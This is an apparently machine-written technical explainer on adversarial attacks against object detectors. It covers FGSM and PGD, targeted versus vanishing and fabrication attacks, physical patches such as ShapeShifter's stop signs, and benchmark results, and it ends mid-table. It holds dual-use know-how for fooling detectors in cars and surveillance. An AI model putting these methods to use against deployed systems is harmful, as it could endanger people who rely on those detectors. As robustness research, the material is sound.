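# Targeted and non-targeted adversarial attacks on object detectors, and how the better choice depends on detector size

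## What does an object detector compute, and how can an image be altered to mislead it?

An object detector finds the objects in an image and gives each one a class, a bounding box and a confidence score. An adversarial attack changes the image slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the detector gets classes, boxes or both wrong. A targeted attack pushes the detector towards a wrong output that the attacker has chosen, while a non-targeted attack only pushes it away from the correct output.

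Most research treats these attacks as a security problem, because detectors are used in cars, surveillance systems and medical imaging. The altered images can also help train detectors. In *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained detectors of six sizes on them. The three smallest became more accurate on ordinary images only with targeted examples, while the three largest gained more from non-targeted ones.

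### One image through a detector

Detectors come in two broad designs. A two-stage detector first proposes regions that might hold an object and then classifies each one. A one-stage detector makes all its predictions in a single pass. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) presented RetinaNet, a one-stage detector. This section uses RetinaNet as its example because the detectors in the 2021 experiments share most of its layout.

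The image first enters the backbone, a convolutional network usually pretrained to classify whole images. The backbone and a few added layers turn the pixels into five grids of features, from a fine grid for small objects to a coarse one for large objects. RetinaNet places nine anchors at every position of every grid. These are predefined boxes in three shapes and three sizes. Each image has about 100,000 anchors, nearly all of which cover only background.

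Two small networks then take the same features as input. For each anchor, the class branch outputs a separate probability for every class. These probabilities should all be low for a background anchor. The box branch outputs four numbers that describe how to shift and resize the anchor to fit the object.

The raw result contains many near-copies because many anchors overlap a single dog. RetinaNet drops predictions with a confidence below 0.05 and keeps at most the 1,000 highest-scoring ones from each grid. It then applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats with the next remaining box.

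Here, two boxes overlap too much if their intersection over union (IoU) is above 0.5. IoU is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if a labelled box is 100 by 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67.

Many recent detectors predict an object's centre and dimensions directly, without using anchors, as Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*.

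### The training loss

IoU also decides what each anchor should output in training. An anchor whose IoU with a labelled object reaches 0.5 takes that object's class and box as its targets. An anchor below 0.4 counts as background, and training ignores the ones in between. Chen and colleagues write the loss of a one-stage detector as

$$L_{det} = L_{cls} + w \cdot L_{loc}$$

where the classification loss $L_{cls}$ measures errors in the predicted classes, the localization loss $L_{loc}$ measures errors in the predicted boxes, and $w$ sets the balance between them. Background has no box to fit, so $L_{loc}$ covers only the anchors on objects. $L_{cls}$ covers background anchors as well.

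This creates an imbalance, with something like a thousand background anchors for every anchor on an object. Each easy background anchor adds little to an ordinary classification loss, but together they can swamp the rest. The remedy of Lin and colleagues is the focal loss,

$$FL(p_t) = -(1-p_t)^{\gamma} \log(p_t)$$

in which $p_t$ is the probability that the detector gives to the right answer. With $\gamma = 2$, an anchor that is right with probability 0.9 contributes 100 times less than it would under plain cross-entropy. Most of the loss then comes from a small number of hard anchors. An attacker who follows the gradient of this loss inherits the same weighting, and will mostly be working on anchors where the detector was already unsure.

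*YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) describes a detector of the YOLO family that gives every box an extra output called objectness, a single score for whether the box contains any object. With 80 classes, each box has 85 numbers: four for the coordinates, one for objectness and 80 for the classes. The loss gains a third term, $L_{obj}$, and a box with no object to match contributes only to this term. An attacker who wants to make the detector report an object in empty background can therefore work through the class loss in RetinaNet, but has to raise objectness in YOLOv3.

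### How mAP scores a detector

The standard score is mean average precision, or mAP. Suppose a test set contains two dogs, and the detector returns three boxes labelled "dog":

| Confidence | What the box covers | IoU with the labelled dog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | first dog | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | a cushion | none |
| 0.6 | second dog | 0.67 |

Suppose a detection counts as correct at an IoU of 0.5 or more, and the boxes are ranked from most to least confident. The first box is correct, so the detector finds the first dog at a precision of 1. It finds the second dog with the third box, at a precision of 2/3, because two of the three boxes so far are correct. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against the share of dogs found, which here is (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 2/3), or about 0.83. At a threshold of 0.7, the third box no longer counts as correct, so the detector misses the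 second dog and average precision drops to 0.5.

The COCO benchmark averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The third box passes four of them, so the dog class's average is 0.63. The mean over all classes, usually given on a scale of 0 to 100, is mAP (also written AP in some papers).

The choice of threshold can considerably change how detectors compare. At 0.5, YOLOv3 and a RetinaNet with a 101-layer backbone are almost level, scoring 57.9 and 59.1. The gap widens on the COCO average, where they score 33.0 and 39.1, because YOLOv3's boxes fit less tightly. Papers on attacks use both measures. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) reports mAP at 0.5, while Chen and colleagues report the COCO average, so a five-point drop in one paper is not equivalent to a five-point drop in the other.

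Redmon and Farhadi also complain that mAP depends only on how a detector ranks its boxes within each class. An alteration that lowered every confidence score by the same proportion, without pushing any below the cut-off, would therefore leave mAP unchanged. To lower mAP, an attack has to reorder, move, relabel or remove boxes.

### Altering the image

An attacker who could change pixels without limit could paint over the object, so attacks are restricted. The usual limit is the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed to any pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale. With $\epsilon = 8$, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Zhang and Wang attack detectors with a budget of 8. Chen and colleagues mostly use 1, the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, and seldom go above 3.

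Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offer an explanation of how such small changes can mislead a network. They start from a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. If each of $n$ inputs changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$. A 512 by 512 colour image has 786,432 values, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the output, because they all move it in the same direction. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow et al. argue that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

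Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), follows directly. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeps only the sign for each pixel value, and takes one step of full size:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct labels and $\theta$ the network's parameters. Training uses the gradient with respect to $\theta$ to reduce the loss, while FGSM holds $\theta$ fixed and changes the image to increase the loss.

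To attack a detector, the attacker can replace $L$ with $L_{cls}$, $L_{loc}$ or the whole of $L_{det}$. Zhang and Wang ran one-step attacks with a budget of 8 against a standard detector and examined its predictions before duplicates were removed. They found that attacking the classification loss also made the boxes worse, and that attacking the localization loss also lowered classification accuracy. This happens because both branches depend on the same backbone, so an attack that disrupts the backbone's output affects both.

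Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the repeated form. It takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a fresh gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. PGD takes more computation than FGSM but usually finds a higher loss, because the gradient at the original image is a good guide to increasing the loss only near that image.

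Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much PGD's result depends on its starting point. For each of five images from two small classification datasets, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better than PGD.

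Extra attack steps may make little difference when the perturbation budget is very small. Chen and colleagues report that a multi-step attack had almost the same effect on their training as a single FGSM step from a random start, and they suggest this is probably because their budget was small.

### Training on altered images

Adversarial training uses the attack to prepare the network. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

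$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The attacker's problem is the inner maximum, finding the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most, and the trainer's is the outer minimum, finding parameters that keep that worst loss low. In practice, the trainer only approximates both solutions. For each batch of images, the trainer runs FGSM or PGD against the current network and updates the parameters on the resulting images.

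Adversarial training is meant to make a model resist attack, but it can also raise or lower accuracy on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on an even mix of clean and FGSM images, and its error on clean digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. Later studies of training on both kinds of image more often found a loss of clean accuracy, and one suspected cause was a standard component of vision networks.

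*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced a way to rescale each internal feature of a network. During training, batch normalisation subtracts the feature's mean over the current batch, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. At test time it uses fixed values of the mean and standard deviation, estimated during training, so the output for one image does not depend on the others in its batch.

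Those averages are a problem if clean and adversarial images have different statistics, as Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. They added an auxiliary batch norm, which keeps a second set of statistics for only the adversarial images. With it, their image classifiers became more accurate on clean images.

### The EfficientDet family

Any claim about detector size needs detectors that differ in size and otherwise share a design. Tan, Pang and Le (2019), in *EfficientDet*, built such a family. It follows the one-stage pattern above, and a single coefficient scales up the backbone, the layers that combine the feature grids, the two prediction branches and the input image. Tan and colleagues give these figures for the six sizes that matter here:

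| Detector | Parameters | Input, pixels | Multiply-adds per image | mAP on COCO validation images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D0 | 3.9 million | 512 × 512 | 2.5 billion | 34.3 |
| D1 | 6.6 million | 640 × 640 | 6.1 billion | 40.2 |
| D2 | 8.1 million | 768 × 768 | 11 billion | 43.5 |
| D3 | 12 million | 896 × 896 | 25 billion | 46.8 |
| D4 | 21 million | 1024 × 1024 | 55 billion | 49.3 |
| D5 | 34 million | 1280 × 1280 | 135 billion | 51.3 |

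Input resolution grows along with the number of parameters. D5 has almost nine times as many parameters as D0 and takes in more than six times as many pixels. With a budget of 1, the attacker can slightly change 786,432 input values for D0 and about 4.9 million for D5. With nine anchors per position, as in RetinaNet, D0 has about 49,000 anchors and D5 has about 307,000. A difference between the two detectors could therefore come from network capacity, resolution, or both.

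Detector size and input resolution can in principle be varied separately. Tan and colleagues also compared D1 to D6 at a fixed 640 by 640 pixels, and D6, the next size up from D5, still reached 47.9 mAP.

### COCO, and COCO with bad weather

The mAP figures above come from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a dataset of photographs of everyday scenes that Lin, Maire and colleagues introduced in *Microsoft COCO* (2014). It has 2.5 million labelled objects in 328,000 images. The 2017 detection version has 80 classes, about 118,000 training images and 5,000 validation images.

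COCO-C is a degraded copy of those validation images. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) created it in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* by applying 15 corruptions in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression), each at five severities. That gives 75 damaged versions of the set, and a detector's COCO-C score is its average mAP over all of them. Every detector is tested on the same damaged images, with no attacker tailoring them to it. Under the benchmark's rules, detectors should not be trained on any of the 15 corruptions, so the score reflects how well a detector handles types of damage that were not in its training.

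Michaelis and colleagues add a ratio, relative performance under corruption:

$$rPC = \frac{\text{mean mAP on corrupted images}}{\text{mAP on clean images}}$$

Faster R-CNN, a common two-stage detector, fell from 36.3 to 18.2 mAP with a 50-layer backbone, keeping about half its score. Stronger backbones raised that share to nearly 57%. Size seems to help less in the EfficientDet family. After ordinary training, Chen and colleagues measured a relative performance under corruption (rPC) of 62.4% for D0 and 61.2% for the larger D5.

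rPC is the ratio of corrupted mAP to clean mAP, so it can rise when clean mAP falls. If a detector's clean mAP drops from 40 to 38 while its corrupted mAP stays at 24, its rPC rises from 60% to 63%, although it handles snow no better than before.

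## What makes an attack on a detector targeted or non-targeted?

FGSM and PGD, in the forms above, raise the loss on an image's correct labels, which makes them non-targeted attacks. To turn either one into a targeted attack, the attacker writes a set of false labels $y'$, measures the loss against those, and lowers it:

$$\text{non-targeted:}\;\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \qquad\quad \text{targeted:}\;\; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y')$$

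Targeted FGSM replaces the true label with the target label $y'$ and subtracts the perturbation instead of adding it. The targeted step is $x - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y'))$, with the same budget $\epsilon$ as the non-targeted attack.

Many papers define targeted and non-targeted attacks by their result instead of by a formula. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual definition by result for image classifiers. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the predicted class changes, and a targeted attack succeeds only if the new class is the one the attacker chose. An attack on a classifier usually gets the same label whether it is defined by result or by formula, but an attack on a detector can be targeted under one definition and non-targeted under the other. This explains much of the disagreement over what to call particular attacks.

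Winter and colleagues write the targeted objective in a combined form, which pushes away from the true label and towards the chosen one at the same time:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left[ L(x+\delta, \theta, y) - L(x+\delta, \theta, y_{target}) \right]$$

### One anchor by hand

For an anchor that lies on a dog, a toy detector with three outputs gives probabilities of 0.1 for background, 0.7 for dog and 0.2 for cat. It computes these from three raw scores, called logits, using softmax, a function that turns any set of logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the detector gives the label.

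With this pairing, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the probabilities minus the label, where the label is a list with a 1 for the named class and 0 elsewhere. For "dog", that is (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.1, −0.3, 0.2). A non-targeted attack climbs this gradient, so it pushes the logits in that direction. A targeted attack descends the gradient for its false label, so it pushes the logits in the direction of the false label minus the probabilities. For "cat", that is (0, 0, 1) − (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) = (−0.1, −0.7, 0.8).

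| Objective | Push on background | Push on dog | Push on cat | Probabilities after one full push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Away from dog | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.2 | 0.13, 0.59, 0.28 |
| Towards cat | −0.1 | −0.7 | +0.8 | 0.10, 0.39, 0.50 |
| Towards background | +0.9 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.32, 0.46, 0.22 |
| Combined form, dog to cat | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0.11, 0.29, 0.60 |

The last column gives the result of adding each push to the logits once. It shows where each objective leads, but it can't be used to rank the objectives by strength, because the pushes differ in length and a real attacker changes pixels, not logits.

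The non-targeted push raises each wrong class in proportion to the probability the detector already assigns it. Cat gets twice as large a push as background because the detector already gave it twice the probability. A non-targeted attack therefore tends to worsen the detector's existing confusions, even though it does not target a particular class.

The size of the push matters too. It would make no difference with a single anchor, because FGSM keeps only the sign of the gradient, but a detector's image gradient is a sum over thousands of anchors, weighted by the sizes of their pushes. Suppose the detector correctly gives a background anchor a 0.99 probability of being background. That anchor contributes a push of about 0.01 to a non-targeted attack. If a targeted attack gives it the false label "cat", its push on the cat logit is close to 1. So anchors where the detector is already unsure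 dominate a non-targeted attack, while a targeted attack gives most weight to anchors whose false labels have a low probability, including many that the detector classifies correctly with high confidence. The focal loss widens this gap, because it reduces the weight only of labels that already have a high probability, and a false label has almost none.

The combined form subtracts one cross-entropy from the other. The normalising terms of the softmax cancel, leaving the cat logit minus the dog logit. The gradient with respect to the logits is therefore (0, −1, +1) whatever the probabilities are, and it doesn't shrink as the attack succeeds. An anchor already classified as a cat contributes as much to the attack as it did before.

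### Detectors with sigmoid outputs

EfficientDet, like RetinaNet, has no background output. It applies a sigmoid function to each class's logit separately to get a probability, and the label for background is a zero for every class.

If dog is again at 0.7 and cat at 0.2, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy for each class, the pushes on (dog, cat) are (−0.3, +0.2) for an attack away from dog, (−0.7, +0.8) for one towards cat and (−0.7, −0.2) for one towards background. These match the table without its background column. The focal loss changes the sizes of the pushes but, for these outputs, not their signs.

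Using sigmoids instead of softmax does change the link between classes. Under softmax, an attack that lowers only the dog logit makes cat and background more probable. Under sigmoids, the cat probability stays the same, and if the dog score falls below the detector's confidence cut-off, the object disappears from the output. For the detector to report a cat, the attack must raise the cat score separately. On a true background anchor, a non-targeted attack slightly raises the scores of all 80 COCO classes, because the correct label for each is zero.

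The objectness score of YOLO detectors is binary, as in the YOLOv4 loss that Choi and Tian (2022) set out in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*. Targeted and non-targeted attacks on this score are nearly the same because there is only one wrong answer to choose. Both push the score down and differ only in strength. When objectness is 0.7 on a real object, raising the loss on "object" (non-targeted) gives a push of −0.3, while lowering the loss on "no object" (targeted) gives a push of −0.7.

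### Attacking the class, the box or both

The same choice applies to the localization loss. Suppose the correct offset for one side of a box is 0.10, the detector predicts 0.12, and the loss is squared error. A non-targeted attack pushes the prediction further from 0.10 with a strength of 0.04 (twice the error). If the prediction were exactly right, the strength would be zero and the attack would have no direction to follow. A targeted attack toward a false offset of 1.0 pulls the prediction with a strength of 1.76, and it would still have a direction if the prediction were exactly right.

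Five early attacks cover most of the possible combinations. ShapeShifter makes a stop sign that Faster R-CNN classifies as another object, by lowering the loss on one chosen class across all proposed regions. Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), from *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017), gives each proposed region a random wrong class, lowers the logit of the right class and raises that of the wrong one. *DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) optimises a small square of pixels so that the detector reports only the square. Robust Adversarial Perturbation (RAP), from *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018), lowers the scores of a two-stage detector's proposals and shifts their boxes towards a fixed, very large offset. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in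 Object Detectors* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2018) changes only small patches of background to disrupt the classes and boxes of nearby objects.

Zhang and Wang sorted these attacks by the loss each one uses and the manner in which it uses it:

| Attack | Classification loss | Localization loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ShapeShifter | targeted | not used |
| DAG | targeted and non-targeted | not used |
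| DPatch | targeted | targeted |
| RAP | non-targeted | targeted |
| Background patch | non-targeted | non-targeted |

The grid is a useful map, but several of its entries are less clear-cut than they look.

For class labels, DAG combines a targeted loss with a non-targeted test for success. Its loss is the combined form, summed over regions, with a specific wrong class assigned to each region. But after every step, DAG drops the regions that the detector no longer classifies correctly. If a dog region is assigned the false label "cat", DAG drops it once the detector classifies it as anything other than a dog, even a sofa. Later papers differ on how to categorise DAG. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a review of attacks and defences, lists it as non-targeted, as does *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020). Winter and colleagues list it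 under mislabelling, the outcome they usually associate with targeted attacks.

ShapeShifter and DPatch both have non-targeted versions that the grid leaves out. ShapeShifter's stop signs came in three designs, two targeted (person and sports ball) and one non-targeted. An attacker printing a sign can't rely on an invisible perturbation, so ShapeShifter drops the fixed limit on perturbation size. Instead, it penalises differences from an ordinary stop sign, changes only the red area, and applies random rotations, scalings and backgrounds during optimisation so that the attack still works from different views.

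DPatch also isn't limited to small pixel changes, because its pixels can take any colour. The default patch is 40 by 40 pixels in the top left corner. In the targeted version, the false labels describe a single object, with the attacker's class and a box drawn exactly around the patch. Liu and colleagues found that a patch could make the detector predict the attacker's class without placing the box accurately. For a patch with the class "bike", the class loss fell to about zero after 100,000 training steps, while the box loss was still comparatively high after 200,000.

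Their non-targeted patch is harder to classify. The formula raises the loss on the true classes and boxes, as expected of a non-targeted attack. But the training description gives the patch its own box and class number 0, which is probably background, since "person" is number 15. If so, the attacker used false labels to train even the patch called non-targeted. Separately, *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) points out that Liu and colleagues never clipped either patch's pixel values to the range an image can hold, so the patched inputs were not valid images.

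RAP, which attacks the region proposal network (the first stage of a two-stage detector), barely counts as targeted on boxes. Li, Tian and colleagues set the false offset to 100,000 for every coordinate, which only gives the boxes a direction to move in, not a location where the attacker wants them. Taken as written, this value also makes the slope of the box term more than 100,000 times larger than that of the class term, because the slope of a squared error grows with the distance to the target, while the slope of the log score never exceeds 1. Most of the attack's effect may therefore come from the boxes. Chow and colleagues call RAP as a whole an untargeted random attack.

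The background-patch attack is the opposite case, with a targeted formula but a non-targeted intent. On each correct detection it lowers the loss on the wrong class that currently ranks second, and in the background it raises the score of the most likely object class. The targets come from the detector's own scores. The attacker never names a class, and Zhang and Wang seem to read the attack as non-targeted. For boxes, Li, Bian and colleagues push predictions away from the true offsets, which they expected to work better than RAP's constant. They also describe a version in which the attacker names the class of the false detections, for example to make a car's detector report pedestrians on an empty road.

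### What the detector then reports

Manner describes the attacker's objective, and outcome describes what comes out of the detector afterwards. Winter and colleagues distinguish several outcomes.

A mislabelling attack changes an object's predicted class but leaves its box in place. This lowers mAP in two ways. When a dog is labelled as a cat, the dog class loses a correct detection and the cat class gains a false one. A vanishing attack makes the detector miss an object, which requires suppressing every anchor that would otherwise have detected it.

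Fabrication attacks make the detector report objects that are not there. If the false boxes all rank below the true ones, average precision does not change, so the background-patch attack is designed to make false detections rank above true ones. Some fabrication attacks interfere with non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes overlapping boxes. Daedalus shrinks the predicted boxes until they no longer overlap, so they are not deleted. PhantomSponges overloads the same step with false boxes to slow the detector, and can do so without removing the real detections.

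An attack can also shift the boxes while leaving the class correct. RAP tries to do this by moving the predicted boxes. ShiftAttack instead raises the confidence of predictions that already fit badly, so non-maximum suppression keeps the badly placed box and deletes the good one.

The last outcome is random output, in which some objects vanish, others change class and new ones appear. An attacker usually gets this by raising the whole detection loss without aiming for a particular error.

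Chow and colleagues built a family of attacks, TOG (Targeted Objectness Gradient), that produces most of these outcomes from one recipe. Each attack is a form of PGD, and the attacker chooses only which labels to use, which loss to measure and whether to raise or lower it. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* the choices are:

| TOG attack | Labels for the loss | Loss | Direction |
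| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untargeted | the correct objects | whole detection loss | raise |
| Vanishing | no objects at all | objectness | lower |
| Fabrication | no objects at all | objectness | raise |
| Mislabelling | the same boxes, with false classes | whole detection loss | lower |

Vanishing and fabrication attacks use the same loss with opposite signs. The loss compares the detector's output with an empty list of labels, which means that no box holds an object. Vanishing lowers this loss to remove detections, and fabrication raises it to create false ones.

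*TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced these attacks in a slightly different form. Its vanishing attack lowered the whole detection loss computed against an empty list of objects, and its fabrication attack raised the whole loss computed against the detector's own original output. An accurate detector's original output is close to the correct labels, so *TOG*'s fabrication attack is nearly the same as the other paper's untargeted attack. Both names are reasonable, because most candidate boxes are empty and the loss on an empty box rises when the detector reports an object there. Raising the whole loss can therefore easily produce many false objects, even when the attack doesn't specifically aim for them.

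In the experiments in *TOG*, each image-specific attack used up to ten steps of about 2, within a budget of about 8. The family also includes a universal attack, a single perturbation that makes objects vanish from any image. Chow and colleagues computed it from 12,800 training images, which took eight hours for one YOLOv3 detector. The attacker could then apply it to a new image in about a thousandth of a second, whereas an image-specific vanishing attack on the same detector took 0.37 seconds per image.

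### Is a vanishing attack targeted?

An attacker who makes a detector miss a pedestrian has chosen the exact outcome, but not a class for the detector to report. Papers differ on whether this counts as targeted.

Chow and colleagues count vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling attacks as targeted, and in *TOG* they present their family of attacks as "the first targeted adversarial attack method on object detection networks". ShapeShifter and DPatch had aimed at chosen classes in 2018, so the claim holds only if "targeted" refers to the kind of error rather than the class. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also counts vanishing attacks as targeted, but for a different reason. It defines targeted attacks by the class label that the attacker specifies, and allows that label to be "background" or "not detected".

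Other definitions leave out vanishing. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) notes that a detector outputs boxes and confidence scores as well as classes, but defines targeted attacks by class alone to stay consistent with work on classifiers. Winter and colleagues call an attack untargeted if the attacker does not specify a target class. Read literally, this definition would count an attack as untargeted even if it hides one particular pedestrian from the detector and leaves all other detections unchanged.

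The formulas support the broader use of "targeted", because in the worked example the push towards background had the same form as the push towards cat, and both needed a false label. In a sigmoid detector the false label for background is a row of zeros, but the attacker still supplies it and lowers the loss against it. Fabrication is harder to classify. An attack meant to create false pedestrians is targeted under any definition. When any false object will do, TOG raises the loss on an empty list of objects, which for an image with nothing in it is the same as the non-targeted attack on objectness.

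The word "targeted" in a paper's title or results table isn't enough to identify what an experiment compared. "Targeted against non-targeted" could describe a comparison of vanishing with random output, or a different test that compares "dog becomes cat" with "dog becomes anything else".

### Choosing the false labels

An attacker who wants the detector to predict a wrong class must choose which one. *TOG* picks either the class with the second-highest probability (the most-likely rule) or the class with the lowest (the least-likely rule). DAG picks a class at random.

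The worked example shows how much harder some targets are to reach than others. For cat to overtake dog, the cat logit has to gain 1.25 on the dog logit (the logarithm of 0.7/0.2). Background has to gain 1.95. In a detector with more classes, a class with a probability of 0.0001 would have to gain 8.9. Wang and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. A non-targeted attack tends to move toward the nearest decision boundary, and a targeted attack becomes difficult when the chosen class is far away. An attack on a most-likely target is therefore similar to a non-targeted attack, while an attack on a least-likely target differs from it about as much as possible. The difficulty of reaching a target is a poor predictor of how much damage the attack does if it succeeds.

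Size limits the choice of target class for a detector in a way it doesn't for a classifier, because some classes are only plausible at certain sizes. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues chose person and sports ball as targets for their stop signs because both are relatively similar to a stop sign in size and shape. They also noticed that Faster R-CNN detected some classes, such as kites, more easily at small scales, and could not detect a truck when it was too small. A sign designed to be detected as a truck might therefore fail at a distance even if the perturbation is strong.

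The larger difference from classifiers is the number of labels an attacker must change. A classifier gives one label per image, while a detector gives one for every anchor or proposed region, and the attacker's loss is a sum over all of them. Suppose ten anchors on the same dog are each confidently labeled "dog", and an attack changes nine of the labels to "cat". Non-maximum suppression, applied to each class separately, keeps the tenth box because no higher-scoring dog box overlaps it. The output then contains a false cat as well as the dog, and if the dog's score stays high, the average precision for dogs may not fall.

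Two-stage detectors make this worse because their regions depend on the image. Xie and colleagues found that after they perturbed an image, the detector could propose new regions and classify those correctly, so they attacked many more regions than the detector would normally keep. They raised the overlap threshold for deleting duplicates from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals per image from around 300 to around 3,000. They then attacked the proposals that overlapped a real object at least slightly and had a score above 0.1 for its class. With regions this dense, any new proposal was likely to lie within a few pixels of one already attacked.

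It also matters whether the labels assigned to different regions agree. DAG draws one random reshuffling of the classes for each image, so if dogs become cats, every region on every dog in that image gets the label "cat". The reshuffling includes background, so the attack sometimes tries to make a class disappear. If the attacker instead drew a label for each region independently, neighbouring regions on one dog would push towards different classes. In the worked example, the average of the push towards cat and the push towards background is (0.4, −0.7, 0.3), which lowers the dog logit but only slightly favours one replacement over the other. To the extent that overlapping anchors depend on the same pixels, a targeted attack with independent random labels therefore acts more like a non-targeted one on the objects themselves.

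The attacker also has to decide whether to assign false labels to empty background. ShapeShifter applies its chosen class to every proposal, while DAG discards proposals that don't touch an object. For the targeted attacks in their training experiments, Chen and colleagues drew random labels for all of a detector's anchors. Nearly all anchors cover background, so most of those labels marked an object where there was none.

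## Which kind of attack does more damage, and does detector size matter?

In principle, a non-targeted attack can always do at least as much damage as a targeted one, if damage means loss on the correct labels. Let $\delta_t$ be any perturbation that a targeted attack has found within the budget. Then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\ge\; L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y)$$

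because the maximum on the left covers every perturbation within the budget, including $\delta_t$.

This guarantee needs the exact maximum, which FGSM and PGD don't compute. Both follow the gradient from a starting point, and the gradient can lead to the wrong place. Take a toy classifier whose logits are 3 for dog, $1+\delta$ for cat and $-1-5\delta$ for fox, where $\delta$ is a single number that the attacker can set anywhere from −1 to 1:

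| δ | Dog | Cat | Fox | Loss on "dog" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (start) | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 1.33 |

At the start, cat is the more likely mistake, and the gradient of the loss on "dog" points towards it. A one-step non-targeted attack moves to δ = 1, where dog still has the highest score. PGD ends there too, because the loss rises all the way. An attack targeted at fox moves the other way, to δ = −1, where the loss on "dog" is four times as high. PGD would also get there if it started below about δ = −0.07, which is why attackers often repeat it from random starting points. But a real image has hundreds of thousands of values to vary, and random starts can keep missing the right region.

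Non-targeted attacks can also fail because the gradient of their loss nearly vanishes when the model is already correct with near certainty. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) show that rounding can make this gradient exactly zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. They found an image classifier whose gradient was zero at almost every pixel value, and PGD was ineffective against it. Dividing all the logits by a constant made PGD work, although this changes none of the classifier's decisions. A targeted loss largely avoids the problem because its gradient towards an unlikely class stays large.

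### Comparing the two on the same detector

The TOG family allows a fairly direct comparison, because its attacks are all forms of PGD with different objectives. Winter and colleagues ran them against YOLOv3, and also tested the altered images on a second implementation of YOLOv3:

| TOG attack | mAP of the attacked YOLOv3 | mAP of the second YOLOv3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.7 | 75.8 |
| Non-targeted | 1.9 | 59.5 |
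| Mislabelling, least-likely class | 16.4 | 69.7 |
| Vanishing | 17.2 | 66.9 |
| Mislabelling, most-likely class | 20.5 | 70.2 |
| Fabrication | 37.1 | 68.2 |

The non-targeted attack did the most damage to both detectors. It reduced the first detector's mAP to about 2% of its clean value, while the next most damaging attack reduced it to about 20%.

In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow and colleagues, who created TOG, measured much smaller gaps. They attacked six detectors with a budget of about 8. Five used PASCAL VOC, an older dataset with 20 classes, and one used COCO. SSD is another one-stage detector, and the number after its name is its input resolution.

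| Detector | Clean mAP | Non-targeted | Vanishing | Fabrication | Most-likely class | Least-likely class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 backbone | 83.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet backbone | 71.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| SSD300 | 76.1 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| SSD512 | 79.8 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
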